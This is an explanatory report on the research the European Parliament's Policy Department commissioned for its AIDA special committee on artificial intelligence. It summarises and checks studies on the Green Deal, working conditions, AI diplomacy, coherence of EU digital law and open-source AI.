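# European Parliament Policy Department research for the AIDA special committee on artificial intelligence (2020–2022)

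## What was AIDA, and who did research for it?

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union. It worked from September 2020 to March 2022. Its members studied what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for Europe's economy, public services, security and democracy, and wrote recommendations that Parliament adopted as a resolution on 3 May 2022. They questioned experts in public, used existing work by Parliament's researchers, and ordered new papers from outside specialists. The Policy Department for Economic, Scientific and Quality of Life Policies, part of Parliament's Directorate-General for Internal Policies (DG IPOL), handled those orders.

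### Mandate, people and powers

AIDA was a special committee that Parliament set up on 18 June 2020, by 574 votes to 41 with 72 abstentions. Parliament does most of its legislative work in standing committees, which each cover a field such as transport or the environment and amend draft laws in that field, while a special committee examines a single question for a limited time. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* required AIDA to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, investigate AI's contribution to growth and the obstacles to deploying it, and study the strategies of countries outside the EU. AIDA then had to give the standing committees an evaluation with common medium- and long-term objectives and the main steps towards them. The starting point was four papers that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had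 issued in February 2020, including its White Paper on AI.

The decision provided for 33 members and a term of 12 months, though the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) counted 34 full members near the end. When the committee adopted its recommendations in March 2022, it had been at work for 18 months, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, a repost of Parliament's press release. EU Monitor's *Special committee on artificial intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA)* notes that Parliament can extend this kind of mandate, and it must have done so.

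At the first meeting, the members elected Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe, as chair by acclamation. The vice-chairs were Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, Geoffroy Didier, Edina Tóth and Birgit Sippel. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, was rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and steers it to a vote. The mandate is mostly a list of economic sectors, from tourism to defence, but Tudorache's stated priorities were wider. In the European Parliament's press release *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, he put citizens' rights and the removal of bias alongside business growth, and mentioned "AI diplomacy", which later became the subject of a commissioned paper.

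AIDA could recommend but not legislate. It produced an own-initiative report, which Parliament draws up without a legislative proposal before it, and the resulting resolution is not binding. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) ends with an instruction to Parliament's President to forward the text to the Commission and to the Council, where national governments sit. The Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation on AI, in April 2021, while AIDA was sitting, but the bill went to standing committees rather than to AIDA.

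### How a commissioned paper came about

Parliament's policy departments provide its committees with expertise from inside and outside the institution. In a study for AIDA, *The role of Artificial Intelligence in the European Green Deal*, Gailhofer, Herold and colleagues (2021) examined how AI could help or hinder the EU's programme for reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050.

The committee requested the paper, and the Policy Department commissioned it from seven authors at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute. Matteo Ciucci and Frédéric Gouardères were the administrators responsible, and Catherine Naas was the editorial assistant. The authors completed the manuscript in May 2021, and Parliament published it that month as PE 662.906. Under its disclaimer, the opinions are "the sole responsibility of the authors" and do not necessarily represent Parliament's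 official position.

This front matter has no information on how the department chose the Öko-Institut, how much it paid, or what the two administrators checked. Their title suggests that officials oversaw the work, which is a weaker check than peer review. The paper was completed and published in the same month, so any review of the finished manuscript could have lasted a few weeks at most.

Parliament gives PE numbers to documents of every kind, including minutes and the AIDA report itself, so a PE number does not show that a text is research. The resolution does not name any of the outside authors. Parliament cited the Green Deal paper there as a "study by its Directorate-General for Internal Policies" (DG IPOL), so someone who read only the resolution could easily mistake the paper for the work of Parliament's own staff.

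It is not always clear which committee commissioned a study. The web page for the Öko-Institut's *In-Depth Analysis on "The Role of AI in the European Green Deal"* has AIDA in its title, but further down the institute lists the environment committee as the client. The study itself lists AIDA on its cover, on its inside page and in its recommended citation, which should outweigh one line on a contractor's website.

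### Which papers were AIDA's

The European Parliament listed eleven DG IPOL texts in the "having regard to" lines at the start of the final report. Two of them should not be counted as AIDA commissions. The Policy Department produced *Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* for the industry committee (ITRE) in June 2020, three months before AIDA first met. *Europe's Digital Decade and Autonomy*, from October 2021, appears without a requesting committee, so there is no good reason to credit it to AIDA.

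An AIDA request is on record for five of the remaining nine, including the Green Deal study and *Improving working conditions using Artificial Intelligence* (Deshpande, Picken and colleagues, 2021). Parliament hired RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, for the latter, as RAND's version confirms. Parliament's edition is numbered PE 662.911.

Franke (2021) alone wrote the diplomacy study, *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy*. It can look like two publications because the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also published it, on 21 June 2021. Agence Europe's *European Council on Foreign Relations warns of geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence* reported it as the think tank's study, commissioned by AIDA.

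The smart cities paper was a briefing, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Artificial Intelligence in smart cities and urban mobility* (2021), although Parliament cited it as a study, which is a longer format. The names of its five authors come from a company blog, Octo Telematics' *Artificial Intelligence in smart cities and urban mobility*. *Artificial Intelligence and Urban Development*, by Pellegrin, Colnot and Delponte, closely resembles it but is not an AIDA paper. Parliament's regional development committee requested it.

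The last of the five, *Identification and assessment of existing and draft EU legislation* (Codagnone, Liva and Rodriguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022), surveys EU digital law. It is dated 31 January 2022 on the website of Parliament's Think Tank, where Parliament's research services publish.

The open source paper's link to AIDA is almost as certain. The Brussels School of Governance announced it as an AIDA publication and called it an "in-depth analysis". Gianluca Sgueo, an associate fellow at the school, contributed to the paper as an expert.

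The evidence that AIDA requested the papers on finance, public services and data is weaker. Parliament's citations give a DG IPOL label, a title and a month for each, but not who requested it. AIDA was probably the client, since all three fit its mandate and date from the same three months as its other papers. The public services paper is the least certain, because several standing committees could have wanted a paper on that subject. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

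| Title | Authors and institution | Date | PE number | Type | Requested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The role of Artificial Intelligence in the European Green Deal* | Gailhofer and colleagues, Öko-Institut | May 2021 | 662.906 | Study | AIDA |
| *Challenges and limits of an open source approach to Artificial Intelligence* | Gianluca Sgueo, Brussels School of Governance, as contributing expert; lead authors — | May 2021 | — | In-depth analysis | AIDA (from the school's announcement) |
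| *Artificial Intelligence market and capital flows* | — | May 2021 | — | — | — |
| *Improving working conditions using Artificial Intelligence* | Deshpande and colleagues, RAND Europe | June 2021 | 662.911 | Study | AIDA |
| *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy* | Franke, European Council on Foreign Relations | June 2021 | 662.926 | Study | AIDA |
| *Artificial Intelligence in smart cities and urban mobility* | Devin Diran, Anne Fleur van Veenstra, Tjerk Timan, Paola Testa and Maria Kirova; institution — | July 2021 | — | Briefing | AIDA |
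| *Artificial Intelligence and public services* | — | July 2021 | — | — | — |
| *European Union data challenge* | — | July 2021 | — | — | — |
| *Identification and assessment of existing and draft EU legislation in the digital field* | Codagnone and colleagues; institution — | January 2022 | 703.345 | Study | AIDA |

Eight of the nine papers came out between May and July 2021, when Voss still had more than half a year before the committee's vote. The ninth, a survey of digital law, came out about seven weeks before the vote.

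### The other streams of evidence

AIDA had three more sources of evidence, and their titles overlap with those of the commissioned papers.

The committee issued its own working papers after its events. A typical one, the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'The External Policy Dimensions of AI'* (2021), gives the main points from two panel discussions, followed by contributions on the outcome of the hearing. Such papers summarise what speakers and politicians said, and should carry no more weight than the speakers did. Parliament cited six of them in the final report, on health, the Green Deal, external policy, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. There are at least two others, the European Parliament's *AIDA working paper on AI agriculture and food security* and the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on AI and the Data Strategy* (2021). The working papers are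 easiest to confuse with the Policy Department's studies on the Green Deal, on which AIDA issued a working paper in March 2021 and the Policy Department issued a study in May.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is separate from the Policy Department. The final report cites fifteen EPRS studies, its longest group of research citations, and some are older than AIDA. EPRS also houses the secretariat of the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a panel of members that has its own studies. A list of AI publications hosted by Venice International University labels *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* a STOA study, while Parliament cited it as an EPRS study. Both labels are correct because EPRS manages STOA's work, but the study is not a Policy Department paper.

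Then there were the committee's meetings. AIDA's website has separate lists for hearings, workshops and meetings with national parliaments, and the programmes and minutes give a fair idea of who spoke:

- On 14 January 2021 four academics addressed the committee. The European Parliament's *Procès verbal, Réunion du 14 janvier 2021* (2021) has the session down as neither a hearing nor a workshop. One of the four, Giovanni Sartor, had recently written a study for Parliament, but at the request of the legal affairs committee. Another, Nicolas Petit, had a recent paper on models of AI regulation, which Parliament later cited in the final report as a European University Institute working paper.
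- On 27 January 2021 AIDA held a public hearing on AI and the Green Deal. The speakers on the programme from the European Parliament (2021) included Josef Aschbacher of the European Space Agency and Guillaume Pitron, a journalist who writes about rare metals. The chair of the environment committee, Pascal Canfin, made opening remarks with Tudorache, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 27 janvier 2021* (2021). That shared event may be how the Öko-Institut came to list the wrong client.
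- On 1 and 4 March 2021 came a public hearing on external policy, held jointly with the foreign affairs committee and its subcommittee on security and defence.
- On 18 June 2021 the committee ran a workshop, the European Parliament's *AI Industry showcase* (2021). Bosch, the cloud provider OVHcloud, two Italian space and defence firms and the maker of an app against online abuse presented their products, as did a Spanish foundation for people with disabilities.
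- On 30 September 2021, after an exchange with a Commission official, AIDA held a public hearing on AI and the data strategy. Microsoft, digital rights groups and university researchers took part, as the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 septembre 2021* (2021) shows.
- On 8 November 2021 members met colleagues from national parliaments for European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Decade* (2021), an "interparliamentary committee meeting".
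- On 30 November 2021 the subject of a public hearing was bias. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 novembre 2021* (2021) lists the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, the director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the head of BSA, a software industry association, among the speakers.

AIDA also held a joint public hearing with the transport committee, which the transport network ERTICO covered in *MEPs debate the impact of AI on transport and mobility*.

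None of this is evidence of a Policy Department workshop. The June showcase was called a workshop, but its programme lists no research paper and doesn't mention the department. The minutes of 14 January, 30 September and 30 November record no presentation of a paper commissioned for AIDA. The lack of one in September is striking because the hearing was on the same subject as the data paper, which had appeared two months earlier. The European Parliament's *AIDA hearing on "AI and Bias"* (2021) page lists background reading from EPRS, the Agency for Fundamental Rights and BSA, and the last two also had speakers on the panel. AIDA met on many other days, and the records of those meetings could still show a workshop or a presentation.

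Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022), a news item of 11 February, reports that Codagnone and colleagues complained, when presenting their survey of digital law, that EU rules had partly lost sight of coherence and simplicity. It is unconfirmed whether they were speaking at a meeting of the committee.

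## What did the research say about the environment, health, work and public services?

The papers for AIDA included full studies on the environment and on work, and one paper each on cities and public services, but apparently none on health. The two studies broadly conclude that AI has many promising uses, but that in 2021 hardly anyone had measured the benefits.

### The Green Deal study

Gailhofer and colleagues sorted AI's effects on the environment by how they arise. Direct effects come from making, running and disposing of hardware. Phones, tablets and similar devices, for example, use about 9.4% of the world's primary cobalt production. Indirect effects come from applying the technology, as when a factory uses AI to cut its energy consumption. Systemic effects follow from changes in how people live and buy. Streaming a film takes much less energy than watching it on DVD, but flat-rate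 subscriptions made films so cheap and easy to get that people watched more of them, a rebound effect that eroded the saving.

Some uses of AI harm the environment because they work as intended. Oil and gas companies, for example, use machine learning to decide where to drill. Greenpeace, cited in the research, reported in 2020 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had contracts for such work with companies including Shell and BP. Running those systems on solar power would not prevent the harm from the oil they help extract.

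AI's main use in energy is balancing the grid. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, so operators need good forecasts and some demand that they can shift to other times. A German project, WindNODE, forecast the output of solar panels and wind turbines and matched it to demand from production lines that could run at other times and commercial refrigerators that could go without power for a few hours. AI can also detect faults in wind turbines and unusual energy consumption in buildings, which use about 40% of the EU's energy. The paper includes no estimate of the carbon that grid management saves.

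The research gave more figures for transport, and the results were mixed. Automated driving could make cars 10–20% more efficient, but the sensors would cut an electric car's range by 10–15% in cities, and empty trips between passengers would add traffic. In a US survey, 60% of people who used ride-hailing apps would otherwise have taken public transport, walked, cycled or stayed at home. Dutch car-sharers caused 13–18% fewer emissions than people who drove their own cars, but car sharing without fixed stations did not reduce them in several German cities. The authors thought it quite possible that fully automated cars would increase emissions.

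Cameras and soil data let farmers spray or fertilise only where the crop needs it. Gailhofer and colleagues relied on a literature review that found cuts in pesticide use of 11% to 90%, with an average of 25%, and cuts in fuel use of 6–25%. According to the review, results depended heavily on the crop and local conditions. The company that sells one such machine claims it cuts herbicide use by 77%. The biggest gap is in livestock farming. Digestion by cattle and sheep produces 42% of the EU's farm emissions, but Gailhofer and colleagues found no example of AI that reduced emissions from livestock.

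The researchers were right to be wary of estimates of AI's total effect on emissions. PwC and Microsoft had estimated that AI could cut world emissions by 1.5–4% by 2030, but this partly credited AI with making renewable energy cheaper, when prices were already falling without it. The Boston Consulting Group, which was advertising its services, gave a higher estimate and published no method for it. The *AIDA Working Paper on Artificial Intelligence and the Green Deal* (2021) reports that Clara de la Torre, a Commission official, cited a bolder estimate at AIDA's hearing in January 2021, that digital technology could cut ten times the emissions it causes. Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre told the same hearing that the assessments so far were preliminary and sometimes too optimistic, and the study's findings support him.

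Gailhofer and colleagues also compared the AI strategies of the 27 member states. Four countries had no final strategy and eight had one without a Green Deal focus. The researchers counted nine more with some environmental priorities but listed ten, because they included Latvia both there and among the eight. This error does not affect their finding that only six countries (Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands) went beyond naming a few priority areas. Only Hungary had set numerical environmental targets, including a 32% cut in ammonia emissions from farming by 2030. A strong environmental focus in a strategy did not guarantee funding. Denmark had already cut the budget for its whole AI strategy from €9.2 million to €5 million.

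The study ends with seven recommendations to the EU:

1. Fund research on AI for Green Deal aims, especially work with no obvious business case, such as monitoring nature or enforcing environmental law.
2. Develop environmental impact assessments for AI systems, and promote or require them before large-scale use. They should cover indirect effects as well as energy and materials.
3. Track more systematically what AI is doing in Green Deal fields, and consider targets, such as a date by which AI should manage a certain share of the electricity grid.
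4. Help sustainable applications to compete, through funding rules and public procurement, and let public bodies run some of them.
5. Open up environmental data, and pay for the labelling that makes it usable.
6. Get more member states to build the European strategy into their own.
7. Press for environmental aims in international AI initiatives, which mostly neglected them, and help developing countries to take part.

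The call for impact assessments was the most pointed, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act only a month earlier. Its binding rules covered environmental damage only where it also threatened people's rights or interests. But the authors admitted that nobody yet had a good method for assessing the indirect effects, so a legal duty to assess them would have been hard to apply immediately.

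### How much electricity?

The study includes two estimates of digital technology's share of the world's electricity use, without reconciling them. One is about 7%, rising to 13% by 2030, and the other is 5–9%, rising to 20%.

The source given for the 7% and 13% is a 2019 document by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, on the EU's code of conduct for data centres. Companies in that voluntary scheme submit data on their own data centres in Europe, not on the world's phones and networks, so the JRC probably took the global figures from someone else's model.

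The other pair comes originally from Enerdata's *Disruptive changes, but rather difficult to establish market projections*, a short brief by an energy research company. Its sources gave different figures for the share at the time (5–9%) and for growth (6–9% a year). The 20% is based on the faster growth, and Enerdata warned that it didn't account for any improvement in efficiency. Gailhofer and colleagues repeated the number without the warning.

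The 20% estimate depends heavily on the starting point. If world electricity use grows by 2% a year from 2018 and digital technology's use grows by 9%, a 9% share becomes 20% by 2030, but a 5% share becomes only 11%. If digital technology's use grows by 6% a year instead, the 5% share becomes 8%. Enerdata's ranges therefore allow anything from about 8% to 20%. The JRC's single forecast of 13% falls within that range, so it hardly conflicts with the 20% estimate, which is the top of the range.

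Enerdata credited its consumption chart to Andrae, a researcher whose forecasts Gailhofer and colleagues also used elsewhere. Such forecasts already had critics. ITIF (2020), a US technology think tank, published a list of misleading or incorrect figures that included a Huawei researcher's warning that connected devices could use up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2025.

Data centres are only a small part of these totals. They used around 200 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2019, or 0.8% of world demand, according to a figure the study takes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Data networks used about 250 TWh, or 1%. If the 7% figure is right, everything else digital must have used nearly three times as much as data centres and networks combined.

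The IEA was not very worried about data centres' electricity use in 2020, when its *Data centres & networks* credited "huge strides in energy efficiency" with limiting growth in demand. *Environmental impacts in the use phase of digitalization*, from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that electricity use by the 13 largest data-centre operators rose from 50 TWh in 2018 to 128 TWh in 2022. Part of that rise could come from work moving out of smaller, less efficient centres, a shift that Gailhofer and colleagues also describe. But the IEA now expects a steep rise too, as Industrial Production's *Data centers will need twice as much electricity by 2030* reports. In April 2025 the agency estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and forecast about 945 TWh for 2030.

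| Estimate | What it covers | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| JRC document, 2019 | All digital technology | 7%, rising to 13% by 2030 |
| Enerdata | All digital technology | 5–9%, rising to as much as 20% by 2030 |
| IEA, in the Green Deal study | Data centres only | 0.8% in 2019 |
| IEA, April 2025 | Data centres only | About 1.5% in 2024, just under 3% by 2030 |

The study's low forecast was that data centres would use 366 TWh of electricity in 2030. According to the IEA's figures, their annual use had passed that by 2024. The forecasts for all digital technology look too high, if anything. For the forecast of 13% of the world's electricity in 2030 to be right, networks and devices would have to use about 10%, in addition to data centres' share.

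A few other numbers in the study need care. It says data centres' consumption will grow "by 180%" to 366 TWh, which would mean a starting point of about 131 TWh rather than 200. This almost certainly should have been growth *to* 180%. The study also gives the 2020 footprint of data centres and communications networks as 1.1–1.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, but its separate estimates from Andrae for data centres, mobile networks and optical networks add up to about 0.3 billion. The larger figure cannot come from electricity alone, because spread over 450 TWh it would mean well over two kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, about twice what a coal plant emits. It may include devices or the manufacture of equipment.

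The authors said nobody could yet tell how much of the energy used by data centres and networks was due to AI. Their most concrete figure was a 2019 estimate that one very large search for a better language model used 656,347 kilowatt-hours. That is a lot for a single experiment, but only about 0.0003% of what data centres used in a year. The estimate does not cover the everyday running of AI services, which hundreds of millions of people have since started using.

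### Health

AIDA had its own working paper on health from February 2021 and held a joint hearing on cancer in May 2021, but neither was commissioned research.

None of the eleven DG IPOL texts that Parliament cited in the final report is about health, and no Policy Department workshop on health for AIDA is known, though an uncited briefing could still exist. The department had worked on the subject before, in *Robots in healthcare* (Dolic, Castro and Moarcas, 2019), written for the environment and public health committee more than a year before AIDA first met. STOA requested a later study of AI in healthcare (Lekadir, Quaglio and Tselioudis Garmendia, 2022), which EPRS managed. Its date makes it easy to mistake for an AIDA paper, but it was finished in May 2022, after AIDA had stopped work, so it could not have informed the committee's recommendations.

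The commissioned papers' closest thing to health research is about a page in the working conditions study. Drawing on a 2018 French government report, Deshpande and colleagues describe software that reads heart traces, helps to diagnose from scans, or monitors patients' vital signs. They expect it to let cardiologists and radiologists concentrate on complex cases and give nurses more time to analyse data and confer with colleagues. They report nothing on whether patients did better and very little on risks to them. That left AIDA short of evidence on health, and critics writing in Euractiv's *How the Parliament's AIDA Report Misdiagnoses the Risks and Benefits* (2022) later found its draft report too permissive on the subject.

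### Working conditions

AIDA asked RAND Europe whether AI could make work safer and better, before making it more productive. Deshpande and colleagues reviewed 25 sources, all in English, and interviewed five people remotely for up to an hour each. The interviewees came from two EU agencies, the International Labour Organization, the European Trade Union Confederation and Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, and none represented employers. The researchers acknowledge that much of the literature covered automation in general rather than AI. Many of their claims are second-hand, such as a McKinsey estimate taken from another review.

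The researchers expected AI to take over tasks within jobs more often than whole jobs. The estimates they collected for the share of jobs at high risk of automation included 14% and 9%, and McKinsey thought that technology could fully replace only 5% of jobs. They concluded that low-skilled and low-paid workers would suffer most, and that countries with little technology and many routine jobs, such as Bulgaria and Romania, would do worse than the Nordic countries. One interviewee doubted that low-wage jobs would be automated so easily, because employers have little reason to buy a machine when people are willing to do the work for less than it costs.

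On job quality, the authors found "very limited direct evidence". They defined job quality by earnings, prospects, the nature of the work and working time, following Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. Workers who lost a job to AI might end up in platform work with an unstable income, though some people might welcome the flexibility. The outcome would depend a good deal on institutions, and an interviewee thought workers would gain more where collective bargaining was strong.

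The evidence on conditions at work is more specific:

- **Safety.** Machines can take over dangerous and repetitive tasks. They can also injure people, and some detection systems work less well in poor light.
- **Monitoring.** Data from devices could show early signs of stress. In practice, most of the literature was negative about surveillance. Workers at the delivery company UPS ignored safety rules to meet their targets, and truck drivers skipped breaks that the law required.
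- **Hiring and management.** Algorithms might be fairer than a biased boss, but they learn from past decisions. A recruitment tool at Amazon marked down CVs that appeared to come from women. IBM had a happier experience with software that suggested training for struggling staff: 3,500 employees in Europe improved and kept their jobs, at a reported saving of $450 million. That is almost $130,000 per person, which is hard to accept without seeing the calculation.
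- **Bargaining power.** Employers who hold a lot of data on their staff have an advantage over them, and some have used location data to obstruct union organising.

These cases show that the harms can happen, but not how common they are. The paper said that both benefits and risks "remain hypothetical".

They therefore proposed that the EU and its member states invest in digital skills and computer literacy, and collect detailed data on how AI affects different sectors, occupations and groups of people. They also proposed reviewing employment rules for the use of AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal, and examining whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects workers well enough against AI monitoring. The last two proposals matter most for conditions at work, because more training would do little about surveillance and would mainly help people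 find another job.

The study's forecast about who would be affected has held up least well. It listed people in IT, law, the media and the arts among those likely to remain in demand. ChatGPT came out 17 months later, and people now use it and its rivals for programming, legal drafting, writing and illustration. Exposure to AI does not necessarily mean losing a job, but it is no longer safe to assume that the risk falls mainly on routine, badly paid work. The study itself cites a patent analysis which found that AI, unlike earlier software and robots, was aimed at high-skilled tasks. It also cites research that judged engineers and lab technicians to be among the most exposed. Its conclusions give these findings too little weight.

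### Cities and public services

The smart cities briefing of July 2021 and the Green Deal study both covered urban transport. In the Green Deal study, Gailhofer and colleagues describe a "digital twin" of Antwerp, a computer model that combines noise data with live readings on traffic and air quality so that officials can test a measure before introducing it. They also describe junctions where sensors tell cyclists and pedestrians from cars and can give them priority. Both are demonstrations, with no measured effect on emissions. The researchers wanted EU research money to go into tools that other cities could copy because, they wrote, many local governments could not afford such systems and did not have the staff to plan them.

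Another paper that July covered public services, and the two larger studies give examples of AI in use there. Romania has had maps made with AI to check whether farmers comply with EU farm policy. In the UK, researchers trained an algorithm on the flow of water through two sewage works, and it detected nearly a thousand unreported spills over eleven years. The public employment service in Flanders used an algorithm to predict jobseekers' likelihood of unemployment, and members of the regional parliament questioned its transparency and the possible bias in its data. A wrong prediction could be more serious than a false alarm about sewage, because it could affect the help a jobseeker gets.

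## What did the research say about diplomacy, finance, open source, data and EU law?

In AIDA's other papers, researchers argued that the EU should treat AI as a source of international power, use more open-source software, share more data and let banks adopt AI under supervision. The last study, on digital law, partly criticised the EU for proposing rules faster than it could check how they fitted together.

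### AI as a source of power

Franke argued that the EU treats AI mainly as an economic, social and regulatory issue, while others, above all the United States and China, treat it as a source of power. She did not want Europe to join an "AI race", but she said that European decisions have effects abroad whether or not the EU intends them. For example, keeping Chinese equipment out of European telephone networks helps the US in its rivalry with China. EU policymakers gave little thought to such effects beyond the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become a model elsewhere because the European market is so large.

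The paper's best evidence is a review of the 21 national AI strategies that member states had published by May 2021. Economy or innovation ministries led the work on almost all of them, and only a handful discussed military uses. Even Italy, NATO's fifth-largest defence spender, left the subject out. France's strategy, by contrast, warned that Europe was already in many ways a "cybercolony", and France was the only EU country with a separate published strategy on military AI. The review may understate what defence ministries were doing, since their plans would not necessarily appear in a civilian strategy.

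Franke described six ways in which AI could change the balance of power:

- Rivalry between the US and China could divide the world into spheres of influence and force Europe to take sides. It could also tempt either country to use AI before it was reliable.
- Authoritarian governments could watch their populations more closely. China was already exporting surveillance systems, including facial recognition to Zimbabwe and Malaysia.
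- Governments could turn to "AI nationalism" and block foreign takeovers or exports. The US was pressing ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, not to sell to China.
- Power could move from states to technology companies. When the FBI wanted to get into a terrorist's iPhone after an attack in 2015, Apple refused to help, and the FBI had to hire another firm.
- Armed forces could use AI for anything from aircraft maintenance to swarms of drones. Autonomous weapons might start a "flash war" before people could react, and allies with different technology might struggle to fight together.
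- Whoever first controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any intellectual task that a person can, might gain unrivalled power. Even a rumour that a rival was close could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

She did not say how likely each of these was. Early in the study she placed AGI "in the realm of science fiction", but twenty pages later she warned readers against dismissing it as science fiction.

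Franke complained that Europeans relied on American research, which concentrated on American worries. The final report of a US government commission on AI and national security had mentioned China 699 times and Russia only 64 times, although Russia mattered at least as much to Europe's security. She was right about this gap. Eight months after her paper appeared, Russia invaded Ukraine, and both sides have since fought with huge numbers of drones.

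Franke reported that some researchers expected AI to make cyberattacks more aggressive, while others thought attackers would use machine learning less than many people feared. In November 2026 CyberScoop reported, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found them faster and cheaper than before, but not novel. That fits Franke's own view that AI would mostly strengthen attackers' existing methods.

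Her main recommendations were a European Security Commission on AI, with members from governments, business and civil society, and a European research centre on AI and security. She also wanted the EU to encourage member states to publish military AI strategies, as it had successfully done with civilian ones. She acknowledged that security and defence belong largely to the member states, so the EU can encourage their work but not do it for them.

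Franke also wanted close cooperation with the US, but saw a conflict in the EU's aims. Many EU policymakers hoped that "trustworthy AI" would become a selling point for European products. If the US adopted the same standards, more people would be protected, but Europe would lose its advantage. She suggested that cooperation start with less contentious work, such as military logistics and machine learning that protects privacy.

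### Did the EU's digital laws fit together?

Regulation was the EU's main instrument in this field. Codagnone and colleagues, from the research firm Open Evidence and Charles III University of Madrid, began their study of digital law with an inventory of EU measures, sorted by type, status (in force, proposed or announced) and policy area. The seven policy areas range from networks and cybersecurity to copyright and online government. The inventory has 48 entries, three of which are alliances or international forums rather than laws.

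They then compared the most important laws, checking who had to obey each one, what activities it covered and whether its terms matched those of the others. They noted that a single company could be a "controller" under the GDPR, a "data holder" under the law on data governance and a "developer" under the rules on AI. The Commission had done little of this work, and its impact assessment for the AI Act had only a few paragraphs on how the bill would fit with other laws.

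The researchers listed 29 gaps in a table. They classed five as already being dealt with by the EU, eight as noticed by the Commission but not acted on, and 16 as never addressed. The total is less alarming than it looks, partly because some entries are political choices, such as leaving military AI out of the AI Act, as the researchers acknowledged. At least one label is also doubtful. They listed AI in insurance as "never addressed", although a Council compromise text from November 2021, which they discussed a few pages earlier, would have covered it.

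Recruitment software shows how the overlaps could work in practice. Suppose that a company buys a program that ranks job applicants:

1. The AI Act proposal treated certain AI uses in employment as high-risk, and put most of the duties on the "provider", here the software maker.
2. Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. Here that would normally be the employer.
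3. The employer might therefore have to assess the risks to applicants' data without knowing much about how the program worked. It was also unclear whether a high-risk label under the AI Act automatically meant high risk under the GDPR.
4. A rejected applicant could look to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a manager had glanced at the ranking first, that protection might not apply. The AI Act proposal offered the applicant no remedy of its own.

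So two laws could apply to the same program and still leave the person it harmed with little to rely on.

A narrower problem was that a medium-sized social network could fall outside the rules on explaining recommendations and rankings. The proposed Digital Services Act (DSA) required only very large online platforms to explain how they recommend content, and an older regulation on rankings covered only platforms where businesses sell to consumers. Another problem was that the AI Act proposal required providers to report a serious incident once they had established that their system caused it, but didn't make clear whether a victim could use the report against them in court.

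The AI Act did fit with the EU's Cybersecurity Act on certification. A high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act would count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so companies would not need a second test.

In six recommendations, Codagnone and colleagues called for clearer links between the AI Act and the laws on privacy, cybersecurity and online platforms, a way for people harmed by AI to get redress, clarity on who is liable when someone breaks the AI Act, and new product liability rules. Gailhofer and colleagues had criticised the same bill for its thin coverage of environmental harm. The legal study's criticism was broader, because it applied to almost any use of AI on people.

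The EU has since acted on several of these points:

| Problem in the study | What followed |
|---|---|
| The AI Act proposal sorted systems by purpose, so general-purpose AI did not fit | The final Act of 2024 has separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Employers and other users lacked information for their GDPR assessments | Under the final Act, they must use the provider's information for this |
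| People affected by AI had no remedy under the Act | They can complain to an authority and, for many high-risk systems, ask for an explanation of a decision |
| It was unclear whether breaking the AI Act would help a victim to prove liability | A 2024 directive extends product liability to software. Courts must presume a defect if a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm |

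The liability reform is only partial, because in 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped people whose claims fell outside product law.

Lawmakers also kept adding rules, and by 2025 the Commission had accepted much of the complaint about complexity. On 19 November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus" of two bills, which needed approval from Parliament and the Council. One would merge several data laws into the Data Act, repeal the older regulation on platform rankings and let companies report a cybersecurity incident once instead of separately under each law. It would also clarify that developers can rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground other than consent, to train AI on personal data. The second bill would postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, originally due from August 2026, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment,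 and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The merger and the single report are close to what Codagnone and colleagues wanted. The delay, by contrast, gives companies more time to work out which rules apply to them but doesn't make those rules more consistent.

### Open source before open-weight models

Five researchers, four of them also from Open Evidence, wrote *Challenges and limits of an open source approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Theben, Gunderson and colleagues, 2021). They reviewed published work, interviewed seven experts and ran an online survey. They used "open source" to mean software whose licence lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. In AI, that mostly meant programming tools such as TensorFlow, Google's free toolkit for building machine-learning systems, and libraries of ready-made functions.

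Most people now mean something else by an open AI model. A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Someone with the programming tools but no weights still has to find the data and pay for the training. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes the weights, so others can run and adapt it, but often keeps the training data secret.

The researchers anticipated the change. They described how Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the code of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and how the group EleutherAI began building a free equivalent, GPT-Neo. The largest GPT-Neo model had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so a real equivalent was still some way off.

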